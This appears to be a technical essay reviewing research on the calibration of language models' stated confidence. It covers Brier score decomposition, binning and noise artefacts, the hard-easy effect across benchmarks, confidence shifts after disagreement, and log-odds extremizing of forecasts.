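Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. The split of the Brier score into these three terms is exact when all the answers in each bin have the same confidence.

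*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to calculate the parts, by comparing three sets of reports on the same answers. For the 1,000 answers in the first table:

- The model's own reports of 60%, 80% and 95% have a Brier score of 0.1251.
- Recalibrated reports of 75%, 92% and 97% score 0.1103.
- A constant report of 86.2%, the overall accuracy, scores 0.1190.

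Reliability is 0.0148, the difference between the model's own score and the recalibrated score. Resolution is 0.0087, the difference between the constant report's score and the recalibrated score. Uncertainty is the constant report's score.

The model's confidence helps to identify wrong answers, but underconfidence lowers its score by more than this information raises it. The model therefore scores worse than one that reports 86.2% confidence after every answer. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, express this comparison as a skill score, the share by which a model improves on always reporting the same confidence. The underconfident model has a skill score of −0.05. Recalibration would raise it to 0.07, above the 0.05 that, according to Spiess and colleagues, Germany's weather service treats as the minimum for a good forecast.

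That gain is possible because underconfidence is often easy to correct. The weather forecasting specialists Zhu and Ebert note that a statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but can't improve resolution.

Murphy's split has two limits as a test for underconfidence. The reliability part squares the errors, so it doesn't show whether a model is underconfident or overconfident. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that the split also gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could reach, because some of the distance between the points and the diagonal is due to chance and won't recur. This bias is larger in small samples. In the example above, chance adds only about 0.0003 to the reliability part with 1,000 answers, but it would add about 0.006 with 50 answers split in the same proportions.

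### Few answers in a bin

A calibrated model that gives ten answers at 80% confidence will get nine or ten of them right about 38% of the time, which puts its point 10 or 20 points above the diagonal by chance. Even in the first table, the point at 95% is weak evidence of underconfidence, because an accuracy of 97% on 200 answers has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The model might well be calibrated there. At 60% confidence, the margin is about 4 points, far smaller than the 15-point error.

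Error bars can understate the uncertainty in a bin's accuracy. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro gave each model 100 questions per task, sorted the answers into ten bins and drew error bars with a standard approximation. As they acknowledge, these bars have zero length when accuracy in a bin is 0% or 100%. A bin with five right answers out of five would therefore show no uncertainty, although an exact 95% interval runs from 48% to 100%. A calibrated model at 60% confidence would get all five right about 8% of the time.

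Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise curve. A language model that is right 95% of the time would need to answer about 4,000 questions to produce 200 wrong answers. With less data, the researchers consider it defensible to report only the slope and intercept.

Chance also inflates ECE, even for a perfectly calibrated model. The calibration gap doesn't have this bias, since chance moves it up as often as down.

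Berta and colleagues offer a more cautious estimate that needs no bins. They fit a curve of accuracy against confidence on part of the data and test it on the rest. For each held-out answer, they calculate the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the confidence if the curve predicts an accuracy above that confidence, and the confidence minus the outcome if it predicts one below. The average of these differences estimates the total error, and the share from answers whose confidence was below the curve estimates the underconfidence part. A poor curve can only lower the expected result, so this method tends to understate miscalibration.

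They tested their method on classifiers of tabular data, using artificial outcomes so that they knew the true error. Versions of the method overestimated the error in 13% to 34% of trials with two-way predictions, while most methods that fitted and measured on the same data overestimated it in 69% to 98%. None of the classifiers was a language model, and many were nearly calibrated, which is when chance affects the estimate most.

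### The ceiling and rounding

If a model gets 98% of a set of questions right, its mean confidence can be at most 2 points too high but up to 98 points too low. Random errors in its reported confidence will therefore usually produce underconfidence. Suppose the errors would move each report from 98% by 5 points, up or down equally often. Half the reports are 93%, and the other half are capped at 100%. The mean is 96.5%, which gives a gap of −0.015 even though the model has no systematic tendency to report low confidence.

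*Overconfidence over the lifespan* makes the same argument about people, who can underestimate an excellent performance much more easily than they can overestimate it. The reverse is true at the bottom of the scale, where a model that is almost always wrong can hardly be underconfident. A user who sees 93% is still getting too low a figure, so the model is underconfident on that set, but this doesn't show that it would also be underconfident on questions it gets right 70% of the time.

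Rounding adds to the uncertainty that models express near the top of the confidence scale. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the confidence reports from ordinary chat models on one test were multiples of 5%, as were 61.1% of those from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If a model has a 98% chance of being right but reports only multiples of 5% and avoids claiming certainty, it will report 95% and be underconfident by 3 points every time.

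Round numbers also fall on the edges of bins. A report of exactly 80% may go into the 70% to 80% bin or the 80% to 90% bin, depending on the researcher's rule. The choice matters little if the diagram places each point at the bin's mean confidence. But some diagrams, including those of Spiess and colleagues, draw a bar across the whole bin, and readers naturally compare the middle of the bar with the diagonal. If the 70% to 80% bin contains only reports of 80%, a calibrated model's bar will appear 5 points too high, which looks like underconfidence. The same answers would look overconfident in the 80% to 90% bin.

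Plotting a separate point for each confidence value the model reports solves this problem with binning when there are enough answers. Michael and colleagues gave 100% its own bin. Another solution is to smooth the curve instead of using bins, as *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did alongside an ordinary ten-bin ECE.

### Noise in the reports

Random error can also make the same reports look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how a researcher groups them. In *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) examined two conflicting results in psychology. Researchers who compared people's reports with known objective probabilities generally found the reports too cautious, while those who grouped answers by reported probability and counted how many were right generally found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three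 studies and showed that both results can come from the same data. They then reproduced both with a model in which people report a true judgment with random error.

Suppose a forecaster considers 1,200 events, of which 400 have a 25% chance of happening, 400 a 50% chance and 400 a 75% chance. The forecaster judges every chance correctly but reports it with a random error, multiplying the odds by three half the time and dividing them by three the other half. For a 75% chance, the odds are 3 to 1, so the report is either 9 to 1 (90%) or 1 to 1 (50%).

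Grouping the forecasts by true chance gives:

| True chance | Reports | Mean report |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% or 50% | 30% |
| 50% | 25% or 75% | 50% |
| 75% | 50% or 90% | 70% |

The mean reports are too close to 50%, so the forecaster looks underconfident. Grouping the same forecasts by report, as a reliability diagram does, gives:

| Report | Forecasts | Events that happen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 25% |
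| 25% | 200 | 50% |
| 50% | 400 | 50% |
| 75% | 200 | 50% |
| 90% | 200 | 75% |

Now the forecaster looks badly overconfident. Every 90% report was an upward error on an event with a 75% chance, so only 75% of the events reported at 90% happen. The calibration slope is about 0.4.

The mean reports in the first grouping move towards 50% because the slips are equal in odds but not in percentage points. From 75%, an upward slip adds 15 points and a downward slip subtracts 25. If the slips were equal in percentage points, the mean would stay at 75%, and underconfidence would appear only where the ceiling cut off some of the upward slips.

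In an ordinary reliability diagram, noise usually makes reports look more overconfident. It can't easily explain a diagram whose points lie above the diagonal at every level of confidence, unless accuracy is close to 100%. But researchers often compare easy question sets with hard ones, and sorting questions by difficulty is close to grouping them by true chance. The 400 events with a 75% chance, taken alone, resemble an easy test. Noise alone brings their mean report down to 70%, a calibration gap of −0.05.

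Michael and colleagues use this argument to explain why language models are underconfident on easy tests and overconfident on hard ones. The pattern also appears on LifeEval, their test in which life tables supply the true chance that each guess is correct. The diagram for a single easy set can help check the explanation. If noise is responsible, the curve is too flat. In the example, the events happen 75% of the time whether the report was 50% or 90%, so the point at 50% is far above the diagonal and the point at 90% is well below it. If a model consistently understates its confidence, both points are above the diagonal.

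Psychologists disagreed about whether noise makes miscalibration a mere artefact. Harvey (1997) objected that those who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to mean something quite different by "overconfidence" than what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. The cause makes little difference to someone relying on the reports, because a 90% forecast that comes true 75% of the time is misleading either way. It does affect the remedy, since raising all of a model's confidence reports would correct a consistent understatement but, if the problem is noise, would make the highest reports even more overconfident.

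### Checks for a claim of underconfidence

A study that reports underconfidence in a language model is more convincing if it passes these checks:

- It gives a signed gap with a margin of error, and states which sign means underconfident. For the 1,000 answers in the first table, the 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to −0.09.
- It shows the diagram with the number of answers in each bin, and the points above the diagonal hold most of the answers.
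- It counts different questions, not repeated runs. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 50 questions in each of four categories and pooled three runs, which gives 150 answers per category. If a model makes the same lucky guess in every run, that guess counts three times.
- It finds underconfidence on questions of middling difficulty as well as on those the model almost always gets right.
- It tests for noise by asking the same question several times and comparing the confidence reports. This won't catch an error that the model repeats in every run, so the slope of the curve is still worth checking.
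- The gap is larger than rounding could produce.
- It explains what happened to missing answers. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe". ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead counted refusals and unreadable replies as random guesses at 25% confidence on four-option questions. Such guesses have an expected gap of zero, so they dilute any underconfidence in the other answers.
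- It gives the prompt and, for token probabilities, any rescaling or combining of different wordings.

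## Confidence stated about answers: overconfidence on hard questions, underconfidence on easy ones

Most researchers who ask language models how sure they are find that the models are overconfident. Xiong and colleagues found this in 2023 and, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues note, also found that more capable models tended to be better calibrated. In the same year, Tian and colleagues asked models for their best guess and the probability that it was correct. The stated probabilities were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, but they could still be poorly calibrated. When Kim and Kang used Tian's request with five small open models, the stated probabilities had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.433.

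Some of the largest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy come from small models on hard tests. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five open chat models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. The models answered 16% to 29% correctly, where guessing would get 10%. Their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy, which puts it at roughly 85% to 98%. It was also 25 to 60 points higher than the token probability of the same answers.

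Faulty marking can produce gaps like this. On another test, ARC-Challenge, Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the models to reason before answering but marked only the first character of each reply. Accuracy fell from about 80% to 14% because the replies began with words such as "Let" or "The". Searching the same replies for the final answer recovered nearly all the loss. Comparing stated confidence with the 14% would have made the models look far more overconfident than they were. But faulty marking can't explain the MMLU-Pro result, since true accuracy would have to be above 85% to close the gap.

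On four easier tests, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability and sometimes worse. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared the size of the errors but not their direction, so their comparison doesn't show whether the models had become underconfident.

### Eleven models on six tests

Michael and colleagues reported signed gaps between confidence and accuracy, and registered their analysis plan in advance. They tested six chat models and five reasoning models, and found a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 points overall. Results on the individual tests differ considerably from this average. The table gives the mean over the 11 models, calculated from the figures for each model.

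| Test | Task | Questions | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic problems | 86 | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25 points |
| HaluEval | Rating a supplied answer | 1,790 | 52.1% | 68.9% | +17 points |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 82.0% | 92.5% | +10 points |
| LifeEval | Guessing an age at death | 751 | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7 points |
| SciQ | Science questions | 995 | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5 points |
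| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 173 | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12 points |

Weighted by the number of questions, these rows average about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both figures are lower than the published averages, but the gap is the same 9 points. BoolQ and HaluEval contain two thirds of the questions, and models were overconfident on both. With more reading comprehension and less trivia, the same 11 models could have been underconfident on average.

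In HaluEval, unlike the others, the models didn't answer the questions but gave the probability that a supplied answer was correct. About half of the supplied answers were deliberately false. A mean above 52% therefore shows that the models accepted answers too readily, not that they were too sure of their own choices. The prompt also presented each answer as the model's own, which may have raised the mean further.

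Ten of the 11 models were underconfident on both SciQ and SAT-EN. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller of the two Llama models, which was overconfident by 3 points on SciQ and 2 points on SAT-EN.

The SciQ result is the weaker of the two. At 96% accuracy, the ceiling and rounding alone could explain a small negative gap. One of the ten, Llama 3.1 70B, was underconfident by only 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error.

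The underconfidence on SAT-EN is harder to attribute to sampling error, because the ten gaps between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from −6 to −22 points, while the margin of error on accuracy was roughly 2 to 5 points. OpenAI's o3 had the largest gap, with 97.7% accuracy and 75.6% stated confidence. That confidence corresponds to about 42 wrong answers out of 173, but o3 gave four.

Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model answered in a readable form, which removed 33 of the 206 SAT-EN questions and 144 of the 230 logic problems. If the questions that models failed to finish were mostly the hardest ones, the remaining sets are easier than the originals, and the full tests might have shown less underconfidence.

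### LifeEval

Tests such as SciQ and LSAT-AR differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. In a typical item, the model guesses the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, and states its confidence that the guess is within five years of the truth. Across items, the allowed error is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. A larger margin makes the question easier, and the model can tell this from the question.

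The answers come from US life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. For a guess of 78 with an allowed error of five years, Michael and colleagues added up the chances of dying at each age from 73 to 83, given that the man had reached 25. This sum is the true probability that the guess is close enough. They could then compare the confidence in each answer with a known probability, rather than with a single outcome that depends partly on luck. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average.

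When the allowed error was one year, the models reported 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it was 20 years, they reported 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. They were overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest items and underconfident by about 12 points on the easiest.

The slope between these two points is

(80.5 − 34.2) / (92.0 − 9.6) = 46.3 / 82.4 ≈ 0.56.

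So when the true probability rose by 10 points, stated confidence rose by only about 5.6. A straight line through the two points crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at a true probability of about 66%. This estimate is rough because it uses two averages and ignores the items in between. A slope below 1 here means that confidence responds too little to difficulty, which is not what it means for the calibration slope of a reliability diagram.

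#### Reasoning models and chat models

The two types of model have very different slopes, which the average doesn't show. Michael and colleagues measured the hard-easy effect with a regression coefficient, the amount by which overconfidence grows as an item gets harder. A coefficient of 0 means difficulty has no effect on overconfidence. A model that reported the same confidence every time would have a coefficient of about 1.

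| | Mean true probability | Mean confidence | Correlation between the two | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.48 | 0.73 |

Most models' guesses were close to the best available, so 1 minus the coefficient approximates the slope for each type of model, which is about 0.83 for reasoning models and 0.27 for chat models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 was the extreme case, with a coefficient of 0.996 and a mean confidence of 80%. It would have scored almost exactly the same by writing "80%" after every answer.

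Some reasoning models may have done well because they had memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each response relied on specific values from the tables, and found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. Calculating a probability from a recalled table is a good way to be calibrated, but it is little evidence of how well calibrated a model would be on questions for which no such table exists.

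The two other reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed almost no sign of this. On responses with no evidence of memorised values, their coefficients were 0.18 and 0.26, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.99 for Claude Haiku 3. Memorisation therefore doesn't fully explain the reasoning models' advantage, although the models also differ in size and age.

The reasoning models tracked difficulty better than the chat models on LifeEval, but they were slightly more underconfident on the easy tests. Their average underconfidence was 6 points on SciQ and 13 on SAT-EN, compared with 4 and 12 for the chat models. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that Michael and colleagues prefer, that noisy confidence reports produce the hard-easy effect. If noise were the main cause, the models with the least noisy reports should have been the least underconfident.

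Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared models with the human pattern of underconfidence on easy tasks and overconfidence on hard ones. They tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o and found them less sensitive to difficulty than people. This finding can be consistent with Michael and colleagues' result, because the hard-easy effect grows if a model's confidence barely changes while its accuracy falls on harder questions. GPT-4o, which both groups tested, had a coefficient of 0.60 on LifeEval. But if the models in Xu and colleagues' study were about equally overconfident at every level of difficulty, their result would count against a strong hard-easy effect.

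### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested newer models. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 four-option questions that they wrote themselves and kept private. There are 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recall of particular words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts. One of the unknowable questions asks for the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

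Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random and reporting 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Almost all of its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and word recall.

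Much of Claude Opus 4.6's low Brier score comes from resolution rather than calibration. It got 76% of the questions right, so stating 76% confidence after every answer would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored about 0.182. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question had almost the same Brier score as Opus, 0.105, and a lower ECE than any of the models.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, even though its overall accuracy was well below the 94% to 96% at which Michael and colleagues found underconfidence. The error was small, however. The calibration gap cannot exceed ECE, which was 0.069, so the model understated its confidence by at most 7 points on average. With only 50 questions per category, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is too wide for any single category to establish underconfidence of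 this size. Four results in the same direction are only moderately strong evidence, particularly for one model out of 15.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, which change how long it works on a problem. This tests the effect of reasoning more cleanly than comparing different models does. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard level and 0.121 at high effort. Scores varied by 0.006 to 0.016 between runs, so raising effort from low to standard seems to help, but there is no sign that raising it further does.

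#### Can a model be underconfident about an unknowable fact?

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that strong models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. The models tended to report 25%, but they guessed correctly "far more often than one-in-four". I don't think this result shows much about the models' judgement, for reasons that come down to the prompt and the number of questions.

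The prompt defined 25 as guessing randomly among the four options, so a model that classifies a question as unknowable and follows the instructions will write 25. That number marks the answer as a guess, but the model may never have estimated how often such guesses are correct. Because 25% is also the lowest sensible confidence on a four-option question, the finding depends entirely on how far accuracy rose above 25%.

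Chance alone can raise accuracy quite a lot. Someone who guesses at random on 50 questions will get between 7 and 19 right (14% to 38%) about 97% of the time. The three runs don't narrow this range much if the guesses repeat from run to run. The human volunteer got 28% right.

The models may also have had real clues. If most kiosks in Madrid were green, a model that knew this could beat chance without knowing anything about the particular kiosk. Reporting 25% would then be genuine underconfidence, but the fact wouldn't be fully unknowable. The correct options might also have differed from the invented ones in some way that the models picked up, though a model could hardly be expected to know in advance that such a pattern would help it.

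A test with shuffled options, several hundred questions and no definition of 25 in the prompt would separate these explanations. Until someone runs one, Claude Opus 4.6's underconfidence in the other three categories is better evidence.

### The wording of the request

Like the definition of 25, the number of figures requested can affect the confidence a model reports. Michael and colleagues asked for a single confidence figure on BoolQ, but on the multiple-choice tests they asked for a probability for every option, adding up to 1. A model that gives 3% to each of three wrong options has only 91% left for its answer. This could account for some of the underconfidence on SciQ, where the average confidence was 91%. It can't easily account for the 82% on SAT-EN, or for models that reported 98% or more on LSAT-AR under the same instructions.

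Karmakar and Chatterjee checked their results by asking for confidence both as a decimal between 0 and 1 and as a percentage. On MMLU-Pro, every model was overconfident under both wordings. Four of the five shifted by less than 10 points between wordings, which hardly matters when the overconfidence is 60 to 78 points. But a shift of 5 points could remove the average underconfidence on SciQ, and a shift of 10 points would remove most of it on SAT-EN. So claims of underconfidence are usually more fragile than claims of overconfidence, because the gaps between confidence and accuracy are smaller.

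The wording of a prompt can also affect whether a reply contains a readable confidence figure. With one rephrased prompt, Karmakar and Chatterjee could read a figure in only 0.2% of replies to a sentiment test from Mistral 7B, an open model. With other prompts and tests, the share was as high as 100%. Averaging over the prompts would have hidden the failure, and the few replies with a number might not be typical.

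Kim and Kang also varied the wording of the answer itself, giving models an answer and letting them write only the probability. Stated confidence changed when they supplied a different accepted spelling of the same correct answer, and it differed little between correct answers and plausible wrong ones. A study that asks models to rate supplied answers, as in HaluEval, may therefore measure how familiar the answer looks as well as how likely it is to be right.

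When Xu and colleagues asked models to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age, the models' confidence estimates followed stereotypes. Calibration measured without a role may therefore be a poor guide to a system's calibration when its instructions assign it one.

Asking a model to reason before it answers makes token probability harder to use as a check. As Michael and colleagues explain, once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", it will give "C" a very high probability as the next token. In their tests of GPT-4o and the two Llama models, token probabilities were generally higher than stated confidence and slightly less well calibrated. This is weak evidence about which measure is better for a model that answers immediately.

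### Confidence after disagreement

A model can also lose confidence in an answer it has already given. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) studied this using token probabilities rather than stated confidence, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with those above.

Kumaran and colleagues ran their main experiment on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They asked it 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities and recorded its confidence in the option it chose. They then told it that another language model, with an accuracy of between 50% and 100%, had answered the same question. This other model was fictional, and the researchers made its answer agree with Gemma's, disagree with it, or appear masked. They also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer or only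 "xx" in its place.

Researchers compared Gemma's final confidence in its first choice with the confidence that Bayes' rule would give. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer (odds of 4 to 1), and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, which gives about 1.7 to 1, or 63%. The model should lose some confidence but still prefer its first answer.

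The table gives the average difference between Gemma's confidence and this ideal. Negative values mean that it was underconfident in its first choice.

| The other model's answer | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

With its first answer hidden, Gemma reduced its confidence after disagreement by 2.58 times as much as it should have, on average. In the example, this would lower its confidence from 80% to 37% and make it switch. Agreement had close to the right effect, at 1.1 times the ideal. Gemma even gave weight to an adviser with 50% accuracy, whose answer to a two-option question is no more informative than a coin toss. When such an adviser disagreed, Gemma switched about half the time on questions where it was initially 77% confident.

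Kumaran and colleagues found a similar overreaction in Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o. They suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential, but they didn't test this.

The name "underconfidence under criticism" is too broad for what the experiment found. Nobody criticised the model's reasoning, and the model was underconfident only when it couldn't see its first answer, which it can see in an ordinary conversation. When Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma its answer, it was slightly overconfident even after disagreement, and it changed its answer 39% of the time instead of 85%. Disagreement still affected Gemma's confidence about twice as much as it should have, but seeing its own answer raised that confidence enough to outweigh this.

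Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked Llama 3.1 8B trivia questions, then sent it a message meant to change its answer. Its token-based confidence in the second reply was much too high, and expected calibration error (ECE) on one test rose from 6% to 26%. The model also changed correct answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse.

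These results are compatible because Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in the model's first answer, while Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in its final answer. If a model gives its first answer to a two-option question 37% when it should give 63%, it gives the other option 63% when it should give 37%. A model that then switches to the other option is 26 points underconfident in its first answer and 26 points overconfident in its final one.

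### How far difficulty explains the results

Differences in question difficulty explain much of the disagreement between studies, mainly because models' stated confidence changes so little from test to test. On BoolQ, SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, the models' average accuracy ranged from 59% to 96%, while their average confidence stayed between 82% and 92%. A model that always states confidence in the 80s will be overconfident on a test where it gets 60% right and underconfident on one where it gets 96% right. Similarly, the models were overconfident on BoolQ, where their average confidence was 92% and their accuracy 82%, and underconfident on SciQ, where their confidence was 91% and their accuracy 96%.

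A model can be about equally accurate on two tests but underconfident on one and overconfident on the other, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the gap between confidence and accuracy. In December 2023, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro asked four models to label 100 sentences as positive or negative and to rate their confidence. GPT-4 was right 92% of the time but reported an average confidence of 78.5%. Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2 were also underconfident, by 10 to 11 points, and GPT-3.5 was calibrated on average. On maths problems, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time but reported 99.8% confidence.

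Some of the reasoning models in the study by Michael and colleagues show the same contrast between reading comprehension and logic problems:

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Sentiment | 92.0% | 78.5% | −13.5 points |
| GPT-4 | Maths problems | 93.0% | 99.8% | +6.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SAT-EN (reading) | 94.2% | 87.1% | −7.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LSAT-AR (logic) | 95.3% | 99.7% | +4.4 points |
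| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SAT-EN (reading) | 98.8% | 92.7% | −6.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LSAT-AR (logic) | 96.5% | 98.0% | +1.5 points |

The two positive gaps on LSAT-AR are too small to establish overconfidence with 86 questions, but the results clearly don't show the underconfidence found on SAT-EN. The GPT-4 comparison is less well controlled, because Groot and Valdenegro-Toro sent the sentences in batches of five and the maths problems one at a time.

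Weaker models provide more striking evidence. GPT-4o got 93% of the reading comprehension questions right and 36% of the logic problems, yet its average confidence was higher on the logic problems, at 86% compared with 79%. Both Llama models also reported higher confidence on the test where they did far worse. If their confidence tracked accuracy with some noise, it would have been at least slightly lower on that test.

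One possible explanation is that models report near-certainty when a question has an answer that can be worked out exactly, even when they get it wrong, and report lower confidence when the question calls for interpretation. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that stated confidence mostly reflects how committed a model is to its answer. That would fit this explanation, since a chain of deductions could leave a model strongly committed to a wrong answer. But none of these studies was designed to compare the two kinds of question, so the explanation needs to be tested on sets of each kind that models answer equally accurately.

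Calibration also differs between individual models. o3 was underconfident on BoolQ, SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, with accuracies from 86% to 98% and confidence between 75% and 83%. On LSAT-AR it was 15 points underconfident, while the three other models with similar accuracy were not underconfident. On LifeEval, however, its mean confidence was within 0.2 points of the true probability. It seems to be underconfident on questions with a definite right answer, but not when it is asked to estimate a probability from population statistics.

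It is hard to say whether stronger models will become more underconfident as more tests become easy for them. On SAT-EN, Llama 3.1 70B got 92% right and the 8B version got 84%, but both reported about 86% confidence, so only the larger model was underconfident. Claude Sonnet 4, however, was more accurate and more confident than Claude Haiku 3, and its confidence was 16 points below its accuracy, compared with 21 points for Haiku 3. ConfidenceBench tested the newest models in any of these studies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but developers have since replaced them. Its evidence for Claude Opus 4.6, from 200 questions and a single wording of the request, suggests mild underconfidence that isn't limited to easy questions.

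## Forecasts of events that stay too close to 50 percent

A forecasting question asks whether something will happen by a set date, such as whether a share price will be higher in a month. The model usually searches the news and gives a probability of "yes". Once the outcome is known, the forecast gets a Brier score. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Many studies take their questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others are generated from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and sports records.

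Hedging on these questions produces under-extremity, because a cautious forecaster lowers the probability of a likely event and raises that of an unlikely one.

### The claim that models hedge

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, make the most direct claim that language models' forecasts stay too close to 50%. Their forecasting system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs OpenAI's o3 ten times on each question, with a separate news search for each run. A supervising model looks for disagreements among the runs and searches again to settle them. A statistical correction then pushes the forecast away from 50%. Alur and colleagues consider this correction essential because, they write, models often give about 60% to an event with a true chance of 85%, and 95% to one that is certain. They suspect that training on human feedback causes this, but they don't test it.

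The 85% and 60% are illustrations, and the two examples of o3's reasoning that Alur and colleagues print are much milder. In the first, o3 forecast whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. It estimated the historical rate at about 61%, started from 62% and cut its forecast to 60%. Both forecasts are about one point from that rate, so the cut did no harm by that standard.

In the second case, o3 considered whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later, and cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to cover unknown risks. This was certainly hedging, but the month included the Paris Olympics, and o3 had noted that records tend to fall at major meets. ForecastBench's questions about swimming records resolve "yes" about 99% of the time, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026). If 99%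 was the true chance, the cut raised the expected Brier score by 0.0003.

The examples look stronger than they are because both events happened, but a single outcome can't show that a forecast was too low. The change in scores when Alur and colleagues corrected all the forecasts is better evidence of hedging.

### Multiplying the log-odds

The correction converts a forecast p to log-odds, multiplies by a constant a, and converts back. This is the same as replacing p with

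pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

Multiplying a forecast's log odds by a constant above 1 moves the forecast away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. Alur and colleagues show that this is Platt scaling with the intercept fixed at zero. They set the constant to √3, or about 1.73, a value that Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed for combining the forecasts of several experts. Fixing the constant in advance avoided tuning it to the benchmark.

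A forecast of 70% has log-odds of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. Multiplying by √3 gives 1.468, which converts back to 81.3%. If events with this forecast happen 81.3% of the time, the correction removes an error of 11.3 points and improves the expected Brier score by 0.113² = 0.0127. If they happen 70% of the time, the original forecast was right, and the correction worsens the score by the same amount. The correction improves the expected score only if the events happen more than 75.6% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts.

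| Original forecast | 55% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the correction | 58.6% | 66.9% | 81.3% | 91.7% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Frequency at which it breaks even | 56.8% | 63.4% | 75.6% | 85.8% | 93.9% | 97.2% |

Forecasts below 50% mirror those above it. If the correction improves the score, the original forecasts were therefore too moderate, on balance, by more than about half the correction, though √3 may not be the right constant.

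Alur and colleagues tested several corrections on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024. Platt scaling adjusted the average of ten forecast probabilities, while log-odds extremizing averaged the ten log-odds and then multiplied the result by a factor. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, and linear regression fits a straight line to the probabilities. The uncorrected average had a Brier score of 0.1140.

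| Correction | Constant of √3 | Fitted to the other questions in the benchmark | Fitted to an older question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Log-odds extremizing | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Every correction improved the score, and the √3 correction improved it by 0.0064, or about 6%. When Alur and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to an older set of questions, it improved the score by only a little over half as much, which suggests that the best correction varies from one set of questions to another. They give no margin of error for these comparisons.

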